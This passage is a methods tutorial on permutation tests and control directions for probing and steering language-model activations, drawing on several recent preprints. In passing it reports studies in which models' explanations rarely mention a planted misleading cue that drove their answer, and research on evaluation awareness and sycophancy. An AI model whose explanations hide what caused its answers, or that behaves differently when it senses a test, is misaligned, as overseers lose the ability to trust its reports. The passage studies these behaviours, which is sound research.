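3. At each layer, subtract the false sentence's activation from the true one's in every training pair, and find the direction along which these differences are largest overall. Use the training pairs to decide which end means "true".
4. Score the held-out sentences, compute the AUC at each layer, and keep the highest.
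5. Toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its labels, repeat steps 3 and 4, and again keep the highest AUC. Do this 200 times.

The real labels gave an AUC of 0.938. None of the 200 runs with swapped labels reached it, so p = 1/201, or 0.005. The swapped runs averaged 0.588, and 5% of them exceeded 0.664. Since swapped labels carry no information, most of the excess over 0.5 must come from keeping the best of 29 layers. A reader who compared the result with 0.5 would take an AUC of 0.64 as a sign of truth, although this procedure often produces it by chance with 45 pairs.

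A null distribution from one dataset also can't be reused for another, because it narrows as the number of pairs grows. On a more varied set of 250 pairs from two public datasets, the same method gave an AUC of only 0.638, but again none of the 200 swapped runs reached it.

In this method, swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of its difference, and the direction along which the differences are largest doesn't depend on their signs. The 200 runs therefore share the same directions and differ only in which end means "true" and in the test labels. A logistic regression probe or a difference-in-means direction does change with every swap, so the researcher has to refit it each time.

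### One relabelling per scenario

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) uses four labels to test whether a model's activations contain information about how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. In one example, a study uses randomly assigned reminder letters to estimate how smart meters affect electricity use. The letters reduce electricity use even in homes that cannot install a meter, because they also contain energy-saving tips. This evidence challenges the assumption that the letters work only through the meters, but it does not show whether the letters lead landlords to renovate. The correct label is therefore "Challenges" for a question about the tips and "Wrong Target" for one about landlords. The other two labels are "Favors" and "Unresolved".

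They trained their linear classifier on 144 prompts in 18 groups of eight, each group from one scenario. They tested it on 49 pairs of prompts from other scenarios. Both prompts in a pair contain the same evidence but different questions, and a pair counts as recovered only if the classifier gets both right.

For the null, they drew one relabelling of the four classes for each training scenario and applied it to all eight prompts. Two scenarios might get these relabellings:

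| Original label | New label in scenario 1 | New label in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favors | Unresolved | Favors |
| Challenges | Favors | Wrong Target |
| Unresolved | Wrong Target | Challenges |
| Wrong Target | Challenges | Unresolved |

Prompts in a scenario that shared a label still share one after the shuffle, so the grouping is preserved. But the labels no longer have a consistent meaning across scenarios, which the classifier needs to predict labels in new ones. On average, one of the four labels keeps its meaning, as in scenario 2, which matches the 25% accuracy of random guessing.

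Kong and Li then refitted the classifier on the relabelled training prompts, scored it on the unchanged test pairs, and repeated this 1,000 times. With the real labels, the classifiers for three models recovered 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs. No relabelled run recovered as many pairs for any model, so each p-value was 1/1001, or 0.001.

The null is particularly useful here because the chance level isn't obvious. A classifier that guessed among the four labels at random would recover one pair in 16, or about three of the 49. One that responded only to the evidence would give both prompts the same label and recover none. The relabelled runs measure how many pairs this classifier recovers without a consistent signal. The method works best if each group contains the classes in equal numbers. Otherwise, relabelling also changes how common each class is in the training data, which could account for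 part of the drop in performance.

### Why the null has to repeat fitting and selection

The researcher fitted her original probe on other questions, so she can keep its scores and shuffle only the test labels. But the scores of a cross-fitted probe depend on the labels of her 50 questions, so each shuffled run has to repeat every step that used those labels. Otherwise, the shuffled results come from a simpler procedure than the real result.

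Alve measured what happens when the choice of model is left out of the shuffled runs. He simulated 40 participants whose data were unrelated to their labels and chose the best of several candidate models by inner cross-validation. One version of the test refitted only the chosen model in each shuffled run, while the other repeated the choice every time.

| Candidate models | False positives, chosen model kept | False positives, choice repeated |
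|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

Each figure comes from only 25 to 30 simulated datasets, so the 24% is about six false positives. The cause is still clear. The first test compared the best of eight candidates with shuffled runs that involved no selection, so its threshold was too low. The top 5% of shuffled runs began at an AUC of 0.667 when the model was kept and 0.719 when the choice was repeated after each shuffle.

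Repeating the whole analysis also fixed the problem with Alve's participant bootstrap, which had produced 20 false positives in 140 null datasets. On the same datasets, the permutation test produced seven, the expected 5%. The test loses some power with few participants. With 20 participants, it detected the larger of two simulated effects in 25% of datasets, compared with 38% for the bootstrap, although some of the bootstrap's detections reflect its excess of false positives. With 80 participants, the rates were 93% and 95%.

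If the folds depend on the labels, each shuffle needs new folds. Alve balanced his folds by label and at first kept the same folds while shuffling, and the shuffled AUCs for the wrist-sensor data averaged 0.471. When he made new folds for each shuffled labelling, the average rose to 0.490 or 0.499 (the preprint gives both). The first average was probably low because of the bias described earlier for leaving out one question at a time, which also gives lower scores to test folds with many positive cases. A null that is too low makes the real result look better than it is. The researcher's folds each contain five true and five false questions, so she can more simply shuffle labels only within folds, which keeps every fold balanced and still allows about 10¹² labellings.

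Selecting a layer has the same effect as selecting a model. Kazei (2026) measured this effect in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a single-author preprint on whether activations predict that a model will answer correctly, refuse, or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). The score is the accuracy of the probe at its best layer minus the accuracy of a classifier given only the question. With shuffled labels, this margin averaged 0.6 points and exceeded 1.3 points in 5% of runs, so Kazei doesn't count a margin of 0.94 points for Llama 3.2 3B as evidence. The bias is far smaller than the one in Vicidomini's study, although both studies scan a similar number of layers. The studies use different measures, but Kazei also had more data, with 784 questions compared to Vicidomini's 45 pairs. A researcher with 50 questions should expect a bias closer to the one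 in Vicidomini's study.

Like refitting in the bootstrap, repeating everything is expensive, with about 644,000 fits for 999 shuffles and a choice among 32 layers. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, another single-author preprint, avoids most of this work with ridge regression, which fits weights by least squares with a penalty on their squares. Its out-of-fold scores are a fixed matrix times the labels:

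$$\hat{u} = \Pi\,\tilde{y}.$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ contains the labels as +1 and −1. Π depends only on the activations, the folds and the penalty, so the researcher computes it once per layer. Multiplying it by shuffled labels gives exactly the scores that refitted probes would have produced. Braun estimates that 2,000 shuffles take 2.4 seconds this way instead of nearly two hours. The shortcut also works for grouped data if the folds keep each question's observations together and the shuffle follows the label pattern. It fails if the labels influence Π, for example through a penalty tuned on them, so she should fix the penalty in advance and shuffle within folds.

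### When the score subtracts another estimate

Braun developed this test to detect contamination, where a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The method trains probes to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions the model has not seen. In simulations without contamination, bootstrapping the questions while keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false positives in 3.0% to 8.7% of datasets, depending on the setting. The permutation test, which refits the probes, gave 2.0% to 2.5%. At the nominal 5% level, the bootstrap was therefore sometimes too lenient and the permutation test somewhat too strict. Braun describes 40 to 60 simulated datasets per setting, which is too few to establish a gap of this size on their own, but the direction agrees with Alve's results. Each question supplied only one row, so the difference comes from refitting, not from grouping.

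Braun's own permutation test then turned out to omit a source of variation. Two sets of questions can differ in wording, and probes detect this difference better at some layers than at others. To correct for it, Braun splits the reference questions into two halves that differ in wording, measures how well probes distinguish the halves at each layer, and subtracts the resulting pattern from the main result. The test treated this baseline as known, although it depends on a partly random split.

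The omission mattered on real data. Braun tested models whose developers had deliberately included questions from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, in the training data either 7 or 50 times. One of four tests gave p = 0.0075. When Braun recomputed the baseline for that test with eight different random splits, its standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the permutation null. Combining the two sources multiplies the null's standard deviation by

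$$\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} = 1.65,$$

and the p-value rose to 0.0745. Braun withdrew the finding, which had other weaknesses as well. The result came from the model that had seen the questions 7 times, while the one that had seen them 50 times showed no significant effect. The new p-value is itself approximate, since it assumes that the baseline's errors are normal and independent of the main result, even though both use some of the same reference questions.

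Many interpretability papers report a probe's accuracy minus a baseline, such as the accuracy of a text classifier or of a probe on a randomly initialised model. If the baseline is estimated from data, the null distribution or confidence interval has to account for its uncertainty. For a classifier trained on the same labels, the simplest way to do this is to refit both it and the probe each time the labels are shuffled.

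### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known use of random labels in probing is older than these tests and has a different purpose. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech has found them in the activations or has learned which words are usually nouns. In their control task, each word type gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, every "dog" in the training and test data might be labelled a verb. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising the label for each word.

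Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe gets 90% on the real task and 60% on the control, while a small neural network gets 93% and 88%. The linear probe has a selectivity of 30 points and the network 5, so the network's higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations.

The control task is grouped too, since all occurrences of a word type share one random label. If each occurrence had its own random label, nothing learned in training would help on the test data, and every probe would easily score higher on the real task than on the control. The control also depends on the same words appearing in both the training and test data. If a researcher gives each question a random label and uses grouped folds, no probe can predict the labels of new questions better than chance, so selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus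 50%. With a random split of prompts, the same control would show how accurate a probe can be by recognising questions. Control tasks therefore measure memorisation, while a permutation test with grouped folds measures the results expected by chance when memorisation cannot help.

Later papers use "selectivity" more loosely. Braun also subtracts the result for random labels and calls the difference selectivity, but each of his questions appears only once, so labels memorised in training cannot help on the test set. An above-chance result on his control points to a fault in the analysis, such as a scaling step that used the test data.

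Other researchers soon questioned what selectivity measures. In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover any property computable from the input, since the activations are computed from the same input. They thought probing should estimate how much information the activations contain, using the most accurate probe even if it is complex. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations, which reflects both the probe's final accuracy and how hard the property is to extract. Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review concluded that a probe's accuracy can be interpreted only relative to a stated control.

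These objections apply most strongly to flexible probes. A linear probe can't compute arbitrary functions of the input, so its success does show that the property is available in a simple form. But even a linear probe can memorise its training labels, so grouped folds are still needed.

### What a shuffled control leaves untested

Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including the wording, length and difficulty of the questions. A probe that relies on any of these will outperform a shuffled control, just as a probe that detects truth will.

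In Kazei's study, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether the model would answer correctly with 82.4% accuracy, 12.4 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A classifier that used only features of the question, including its subject and expected difficulty, reached 80.0%, so the activations added just 2.4 points. A comparison with shuffled labels alone would have made the probe's result look strong. When the task was to distinguish refusals from confabulations, the probe beat the best question-only classifier by 7.4 points, which is much better evidence that the activations contain information beyond the question features.

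Shuffling the labels doesn't test whether the probe adds anything to an informative text classifier, because it leaves neither of them with any signal. Kazei's null therefore mainly measures the bias from choosing a layer. To compare the probe with the text classifier, the researcher can resample questions and recompute both accuracies on each draw. Kong and Li did this with their pairs and found an average accuracy across classes of 0.659 using activations for the full prompt, compared with 0.498 when the model was given only the evidence (95% interval for the difference, 0.05 to 0.28). She could also shuffle labels only among questions to which the text classifier gives similar scores, which preserves most of the wording's influence.

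Study design can remove some shortcuts before any test. Vicidomini reads activations at the final full stop because that token is the same in both sentences of a pair. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, and the AUC at the embedding layer averaged 0.534 across six models, although the model has computed nothing at that point. With the full stop, it is exactly 0.5. Identical final tokens don't rule out every shortcut, since later layers can carry information about the differing words to the full stop.

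A small p-value is also weak evidence that an effect is large or that it generalizes. Kong and Li's p-value of 0.001 was for a classifier that recovered 21 of 49 pairs, with a 95% interval from 31% to 57%. In Vicidomini's study, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.98 on new affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones, the same reversal that Poulis and colleagues found. A shuffled control cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

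## Control directions for steering and ablation claims

To test whether a model uses a direction, the researcher has to change the activations along it and see how the output changes. Suppose she removes her truth direction at layer 12 and the model's answers change. Any large enough disturbance of layer 12 would change some answers, so this result alone is weak evidence that the model uses the truth direction. She has to repeat the intervention with control directions, which have no consistent relation to truth, and compare the effects.

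### Why a decodable direction may be unused

A model could store truth in the first of an activation's 4,096 numbers and never use that number again. A probe could then read truth perfectly from the first number, even though the model's output would depend only on the second, which varies between questions for unrelated reasons.

A direction fitted on a few dozen questions will also have a nonzero second number, because the true questions happen to have a higher average there. If the difference in means is 2 in the first number, 0.9 in the second and zero elsewhere, the direction rescaled to length 1 has 0.41 in the second number, so adding it raises the output by 0.41. A random direction of the same length typically has only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, in that position. The truth direction therefore looks 26 times as effective as a random one, even though the model makes no use of truth.

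Refitting the direction on shuffled labels exposes the mistake. The refitted direction also captures accidental differences in the second number, so it moves the output about as much as the direction fitted to the real labels.

### Four kinds of control direction

| Control direction | How to make it | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw every number from the same normal distribution | Length | The activations' geometry, the fitting procedure, the labels |
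| Covariance-matched | Draw from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance | Length, and a tendency to follow the directions in which activations vary most | The fitting procedure, the labels |
| Shuffled-label | Shuffle the labels and refit | The activations and the fitting procedure | The link between labels and activations |
| Sign-flipped | Reverse each item's true–false difference on a coin toss, then average | The pairing, the fitting procedure, and each difference up to its sign | The shared orientation of the differences |

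If each item supplies one true–false pair, flipping signs is the same as shuffling labels within items.

Many papers use only random directions as controls. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes its steering effects to the orientation of its direction because random directions, tested in a single generation run, caused no clear change. This rules out the possibility that any push of that size would have the same effect. But a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to every direction of interest, so this control can miss similar effects from other structured directions. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the steering vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.175 for a random direction. Three other structured directions of equal length had effects of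 0.612 to 0.665, so the effect was not specific to the task. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of its four comparison directions exceeded 0.085.

Covariance-matched directions are a stronger control than purely random ones because models tend to respond more to changes in directions where activations naturally vary. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that covariance-matched directions changed GPT-2's output more than purely random ones of the same length. Earlier work had used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, and their reconstruction errors had seemed to disturb the model abnormally. Most of this abnormality disappeared when the errors were compared with covariance-matched directions, though the comparison varied between layers.

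Some steering effects clearly exceed the shuffled-label control. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), a direction for a model's yes-or-no verdicts shifted the output by 2.39 logits per unit of strength, compared with 0.002 for shuffled labels. Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that fitted directions also clearly outperformed shuffled ones in a study of four models and seven behaviours.

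In steering, control effects can average close to zero even if each control moves the output a lot. Shuffling is as likely to produce a direction $v$ as its opposite $-v$, and at small doses the two have opposite effects, which cancel in the average. Papers should therefore also report the spread of the control effects. Ablation avoids this problem because removing $v$ and removing $-v$ are the same operation.

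### How much of the target a sign flip keeps

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, fitted on 128 pairs, with 320 random directions and 320 sign-flipped ones. Its average effect was 4.23. None of the random directions matched that, but four of the sign-flipped ones did. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.009 for the random control, which met the study's threshold of 0.01, and 0.016 for the sign-flipped control, which did not.

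The sign-flipped directions were often close to the real one. Their cosine similarities with the real direction had a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions. A quarter of the sign-flipped directions had similarities above 0.5, and all four directions that matched the real direction's effect had similarities above 0.8.

To see why, let $d_i$ be the difference for pair i and u the unit vector along the average of the n differences. After random sign flips, the average difference has a component along u with a standard deviation of $\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square. Its total length is about $\text{rms}(\|d_i\|)/\sqrt{n}$. The $\sqrt{n}$ cancels, so the cosine similarity has a standard deviation of roughly

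$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}(\|d_i\|)}.$$

If every difference has length 5 and a component of 3 along u, A is 0.6, almost the value that Luo and colleagues calculated for their data. Collecting more pairs does not reduce A.

Adding more pairs does change the lengths of the averages. With 128 pairs, the real average has a length of about 3 and a typical sign-flipped one about $5/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.44. Scaling all directions to the same strength removes this sevenfold gap, which was the clearest sign that the real differences agree with one another. The comparison then tests only whether the real direction's orientation is unusually effective. Luo and colleagues don't think this makes the test invalid, but they recommend publishing A and the cosine similarities so that readers know what the control could distinguish.

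### A cue with a known effect

The preprint *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses two of these controls to study whether a model's explanation of an answer depends on what caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh introduced a known cause by putting a cue before each multiple-choice question: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." Option X was always wrong. The cue made three models choose X 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations mentioned it in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

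Every question also has a second version in which the cue names another wrong option, X′. In both versions, the prompt then asks the model why it chose X, whatever it would have answered. For question i with a cue naming option c, Eftekharizadeh takes the activation at the end of the question and splits it into a part due to the question, a part due to the named option (the option effect) and noise:

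$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}.$$

Subtracting one version from the other removes the question's contribution to the activation and leaves $d_i = \beta_{X'} - \beta_X + \varepsilon_i$. Least squares then combines the differences from all questions. If changing the cue from A to B shifts the activation by (2, 0) in one question, and changing it from B to C shifts it by (−1, 3) in another, the estimated shift from A to C is (1, 3), even though the cue didn't change from A to C in any question. An earlier method that used one direction for all questions failed because 20 questions contained 14 different pairs of options.

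Eftekharizadeh cross-fitted the option effects in five folds and used the layer where these effects best predicted held-out differences on separate development questions. On the test questions, the predictions had an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, so the cue was almost perfectly decodable.

The two interventions were erasing and replacing. Erasing removes the component of the activation $h$ along the unit direction $v$, giving $h - (h \cdot v)v$. Replacing sets that component to its value under the other cue. The outcome is how far the probabilities for the explanation's first token move towards their values under the other cue, as a percentage of the movement caused by changing the cue itself.

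One control uses shuffled labels, and the other is covariance-matched. For the shuffled-label control, each training question gets its own random relabelling of the options, so one question's change from A to C might be recorded as D to B, and another's as C to A. Eftekharizadeh refits the option effects to these labels and takes the direction for the test question's original pair. A single relabelling shared by all questions wouldn't work, because each test question would receive the real direction for some other pair of options.

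| Model | Effect of erasing, % (95% interval) | Effect of replacing, % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00 (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001 (−0.015 to 0.013) | 0.012 (0.001 to 0.022) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.047 (0.020 to 0.075) |

The strongest result is for erasing in Llama-3.2-3B, where R² was 0.95. The covariance-matched directions moved the output slightly the other way, by −0.03% to −0.10%, so the real direction's effect was clearly larger than theirs. But the shuffled-label directions had effects of 0.17% to 0.22%, or 61% to 76% of the real direction's effect. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on correct cue labels. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue is "not established", since the explanation could depend on the cue through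 another layer, another direction or a nonlinear code.

Patching needs the same kind of control. In an early test on Qwen3-1.7B, inserting activations from a run with the original cue moved the output by 0.194 on the same scale, where 1 is the full effect of changing the cue. Inserting activations from a run with the other cue moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whichever cue it had, and Eftekharizadeh traced this effect to misaligned token positions.

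### Paired differences and ratios

Let θ be the real direction's average effect over the questions and $\theta_0$ the control's. The paired excess is $\theta - \theta_0$, and the ratio is

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}.$$

Eftekharizadeh draws 10,000 bootstrap samples of questions and recomputes both averages on each sample. A direction passes if the interval for θ excludes zero, the upper end of the 95% interval for R is below 0.5, and the interval for $\theta_0$ lies between −10% and +10% of the effect of changing the cue. Every comparison met the last condition, which is too loose to distinguish an effect of 0.28% from one of 0.19%.

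The excess and the ratio can support different conclusions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the excess over the shuffled-label control was 0.11, 0.07 and 0.11 percentage points for three random seeds, and the interval excluded zero for two of them. The correct labels probably add something, but based on the ratio, they account for the smaller part of the effect.

With the covariance-matched control, the excess and the ratio disagree in the opposite way. The excess over this control was significant for all three seeds, so testing the excess alone would have missed the problem. The ratio failed the 0.5 rule for two of the seeds because it uses absolute values, which count a control that moves the output the wrong way as if it reproduced the effect. Dividing signed effects would avoid this.

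The ratio also becomes meaningless when θ is near zero. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the real direction had an effect of 0.0044% and erasing the covariance-matched control had an effect of up to 0.55%, so the ratio reached 124. The bootstrap intervals for such ratios ended at 54 or less, well below the ratios. The standard error of θ is 0.15%, so its absolute value in a bootstrap draw is typically about 0.1%, which gives ratios nearer 5. Eftekharizadeh therefore interprets the ratio only if θ differs from zero. Another solution, for a positive θ, is to compute $\theta_0 - 0.5\,\theta$ in each draw and check whether its interval lies below zero. This tests whether the ratio is below 0.5 without dividing by θ.

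### The size of the edit

Giving all directions length 1 does not make their edits equal. Take the activation (3, 4) and erase three different unit directions:

| Direction | Component removed |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

A control direction is useless if erasing it changes nothing. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checked for this by counting how many answers changed when it erased a random direction. The wording changed in 42 of 50 answers in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, so the control did disturb the model.

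Eftekharizadeh measured the size of every edit. For erasing in Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled-label edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so larger edits can't explain why this control did so well. The covariance-matched edits were about 1.9 times as large. In Qwen3-8B, the edits for both controls were 1.5 to 3.5 times as large as those for the real direction.

For replacing, the control directions always produced much smaller edits than the real direction, and the design makes this almost inevitable. The size of the edit is the component of $h_i(X') - h_i(X)$ along the direction, and the real direction was fitted to point along that difference. The better the cue can be decoded, the larger the real edit is compared with any control.

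With steering, adding vectors of equal length makes the edits equal in size, but the model may still be more sensitive to some directions than others. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted the strength of each direction until all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

### The model that passed

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested after the other three models, met all three conditions for replacing. The shuffled-label control reproduced 16% to 23% of the effect, and the covariance-matched control reproduced 1% to 4%. Eftekharizadeh reports this as a pass but gives two other explanations for the result.

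The real edits were nearly three times as large as the shuffled-label edits and about twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, shuffled-label edits as large as the real ones would have reproduced about half of the real effect, which is right at the limit of 0.5.

The other is that changing which option the cue names also changes whether the cue agrees with the answer. The model always explains why it chose X, so a cue naming X agrees with the answer and a cue naming X′ contradicts it. The disagreement itself may change the explanation, whichever option the cue names. Equalising the edits wouldn't separate this effect from the effect of the option named, so a different design would be needed.

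The effect is also tiny, only 0.047% of the effect of changing the cue. Another result for the same model had already failed to replicate. Erasing had a significant effect of 0.18% on the questions used to finalise the design, but an effect of −0.06% on the test questions.

### Sign flips applied to published directions

Sign flips can also test directions that researchers use only to read a model's activations. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), another single-author preprint, examines four published directions for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested. Each direction is an average difference over 204 paired prompts. A direction's score is the largest distance between its AUC and 0.5 across layers, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero.

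Noël randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference, averaged the differences, and scored the result in the same way, repeating this 200 times. The released code contains two prompt formats, system and user, with no record of which one produced the published scores, so Noël ran the test with both. A direction passed if its published score was at least two standard deviations above the average of the sign-flipped scores. One of the four directions passed with the system format and two with the user format, but none passed with both.

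The sign-flipped directions averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the sign-flipped averages were 0.220 and 0.203. These averages are high partly because the test set is easy to separate. It contrasts multiple-choice questions with ordinary user requests, and a classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUC of 0.993, so many directions that respond to format will score well.

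A direction can also outperform its sign-flipped controls and still depend on the prompts used to fit it. Noël built 36 directions per model from six descriptions of an evaluation and six of normal use, wrapped around identical tasks. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the wording. Adding tasks would hardly help. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably takes about nine wordings, if the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. This estimate is rough because it uses only four models, but the correlation also changed sign with the wording in two other model families.

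Different directions may work equally well for steering. Joschka Braun (2025), in the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat with seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall. Successful steering is therefore better evidence that a vector changes a behaviour than that the vector is the model's only direction for that behaviour.

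### Variation over items and over control draws

The measured difference between a direction's effect and that of random controls depends on which questions were sampled and which controls were drawn. A bootstrap over questions that keeps the drawn controls fixed measures only the uncertainty from sampling questions.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories towards or away from social events and used one random direction as a control. At one strength, the random direction lowered the share of such events by 6.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 11.2. The interval shows that this direction had an effect, but it doesn't indicate what other random directions would do, a limit the paper acknowledges. The steering results still hold, since the fitted direction differed from the random one by 18 to 24 points at that strength.

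Eftekharizadeh used three seeds, but they change only the controls. The 335 questions in the Llama-3.2-3B test, the fitted direction and its effect of 0.28% are the same each time. If these questions respond unusually strongly to the real direction, the excess over the controls is too large for all three seeds. A result that is significant "in all three seeds" therefore hasn't been replicated three times on new questions.

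The two sources of uncertainty are similar in size here. The real effect has a standard error of 0.033 percentage points over questions, and the three shuffled-label effects have a standard deviation of 0.026. Averaging over 300 control draws instead of three would make the control's contribution negligible but would not reduce the uncertainty over questions. As with the cross-fitted scores, the bootstrap also doesn't account for how much the real direction would change if it were fitted on other questions.

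Three draws are also too few for a permutation test. Even if the real direction beats all three, the p-value is 1/4. Luo and colleagues used 320 draws after finding that 100 were too few to meet their threshold of 0.01. With 100 draws, the smallest possible p-value after correction for three types of control was 3/101.

If the researcher can run several hundred control draws, she should run each one on all 50 questions. She can then report how much the real direction's effect exceeds the average control's, with an interval from resampling questions, and separately the share of controls that match or beat the real direction. Otherwise, she can draw a fresh control for each question and use it for all eight prompts. If she resamples questions, the interval for the average excess then includes the variation between draws, but she can no longer tell how often a single control would match the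 real direction.
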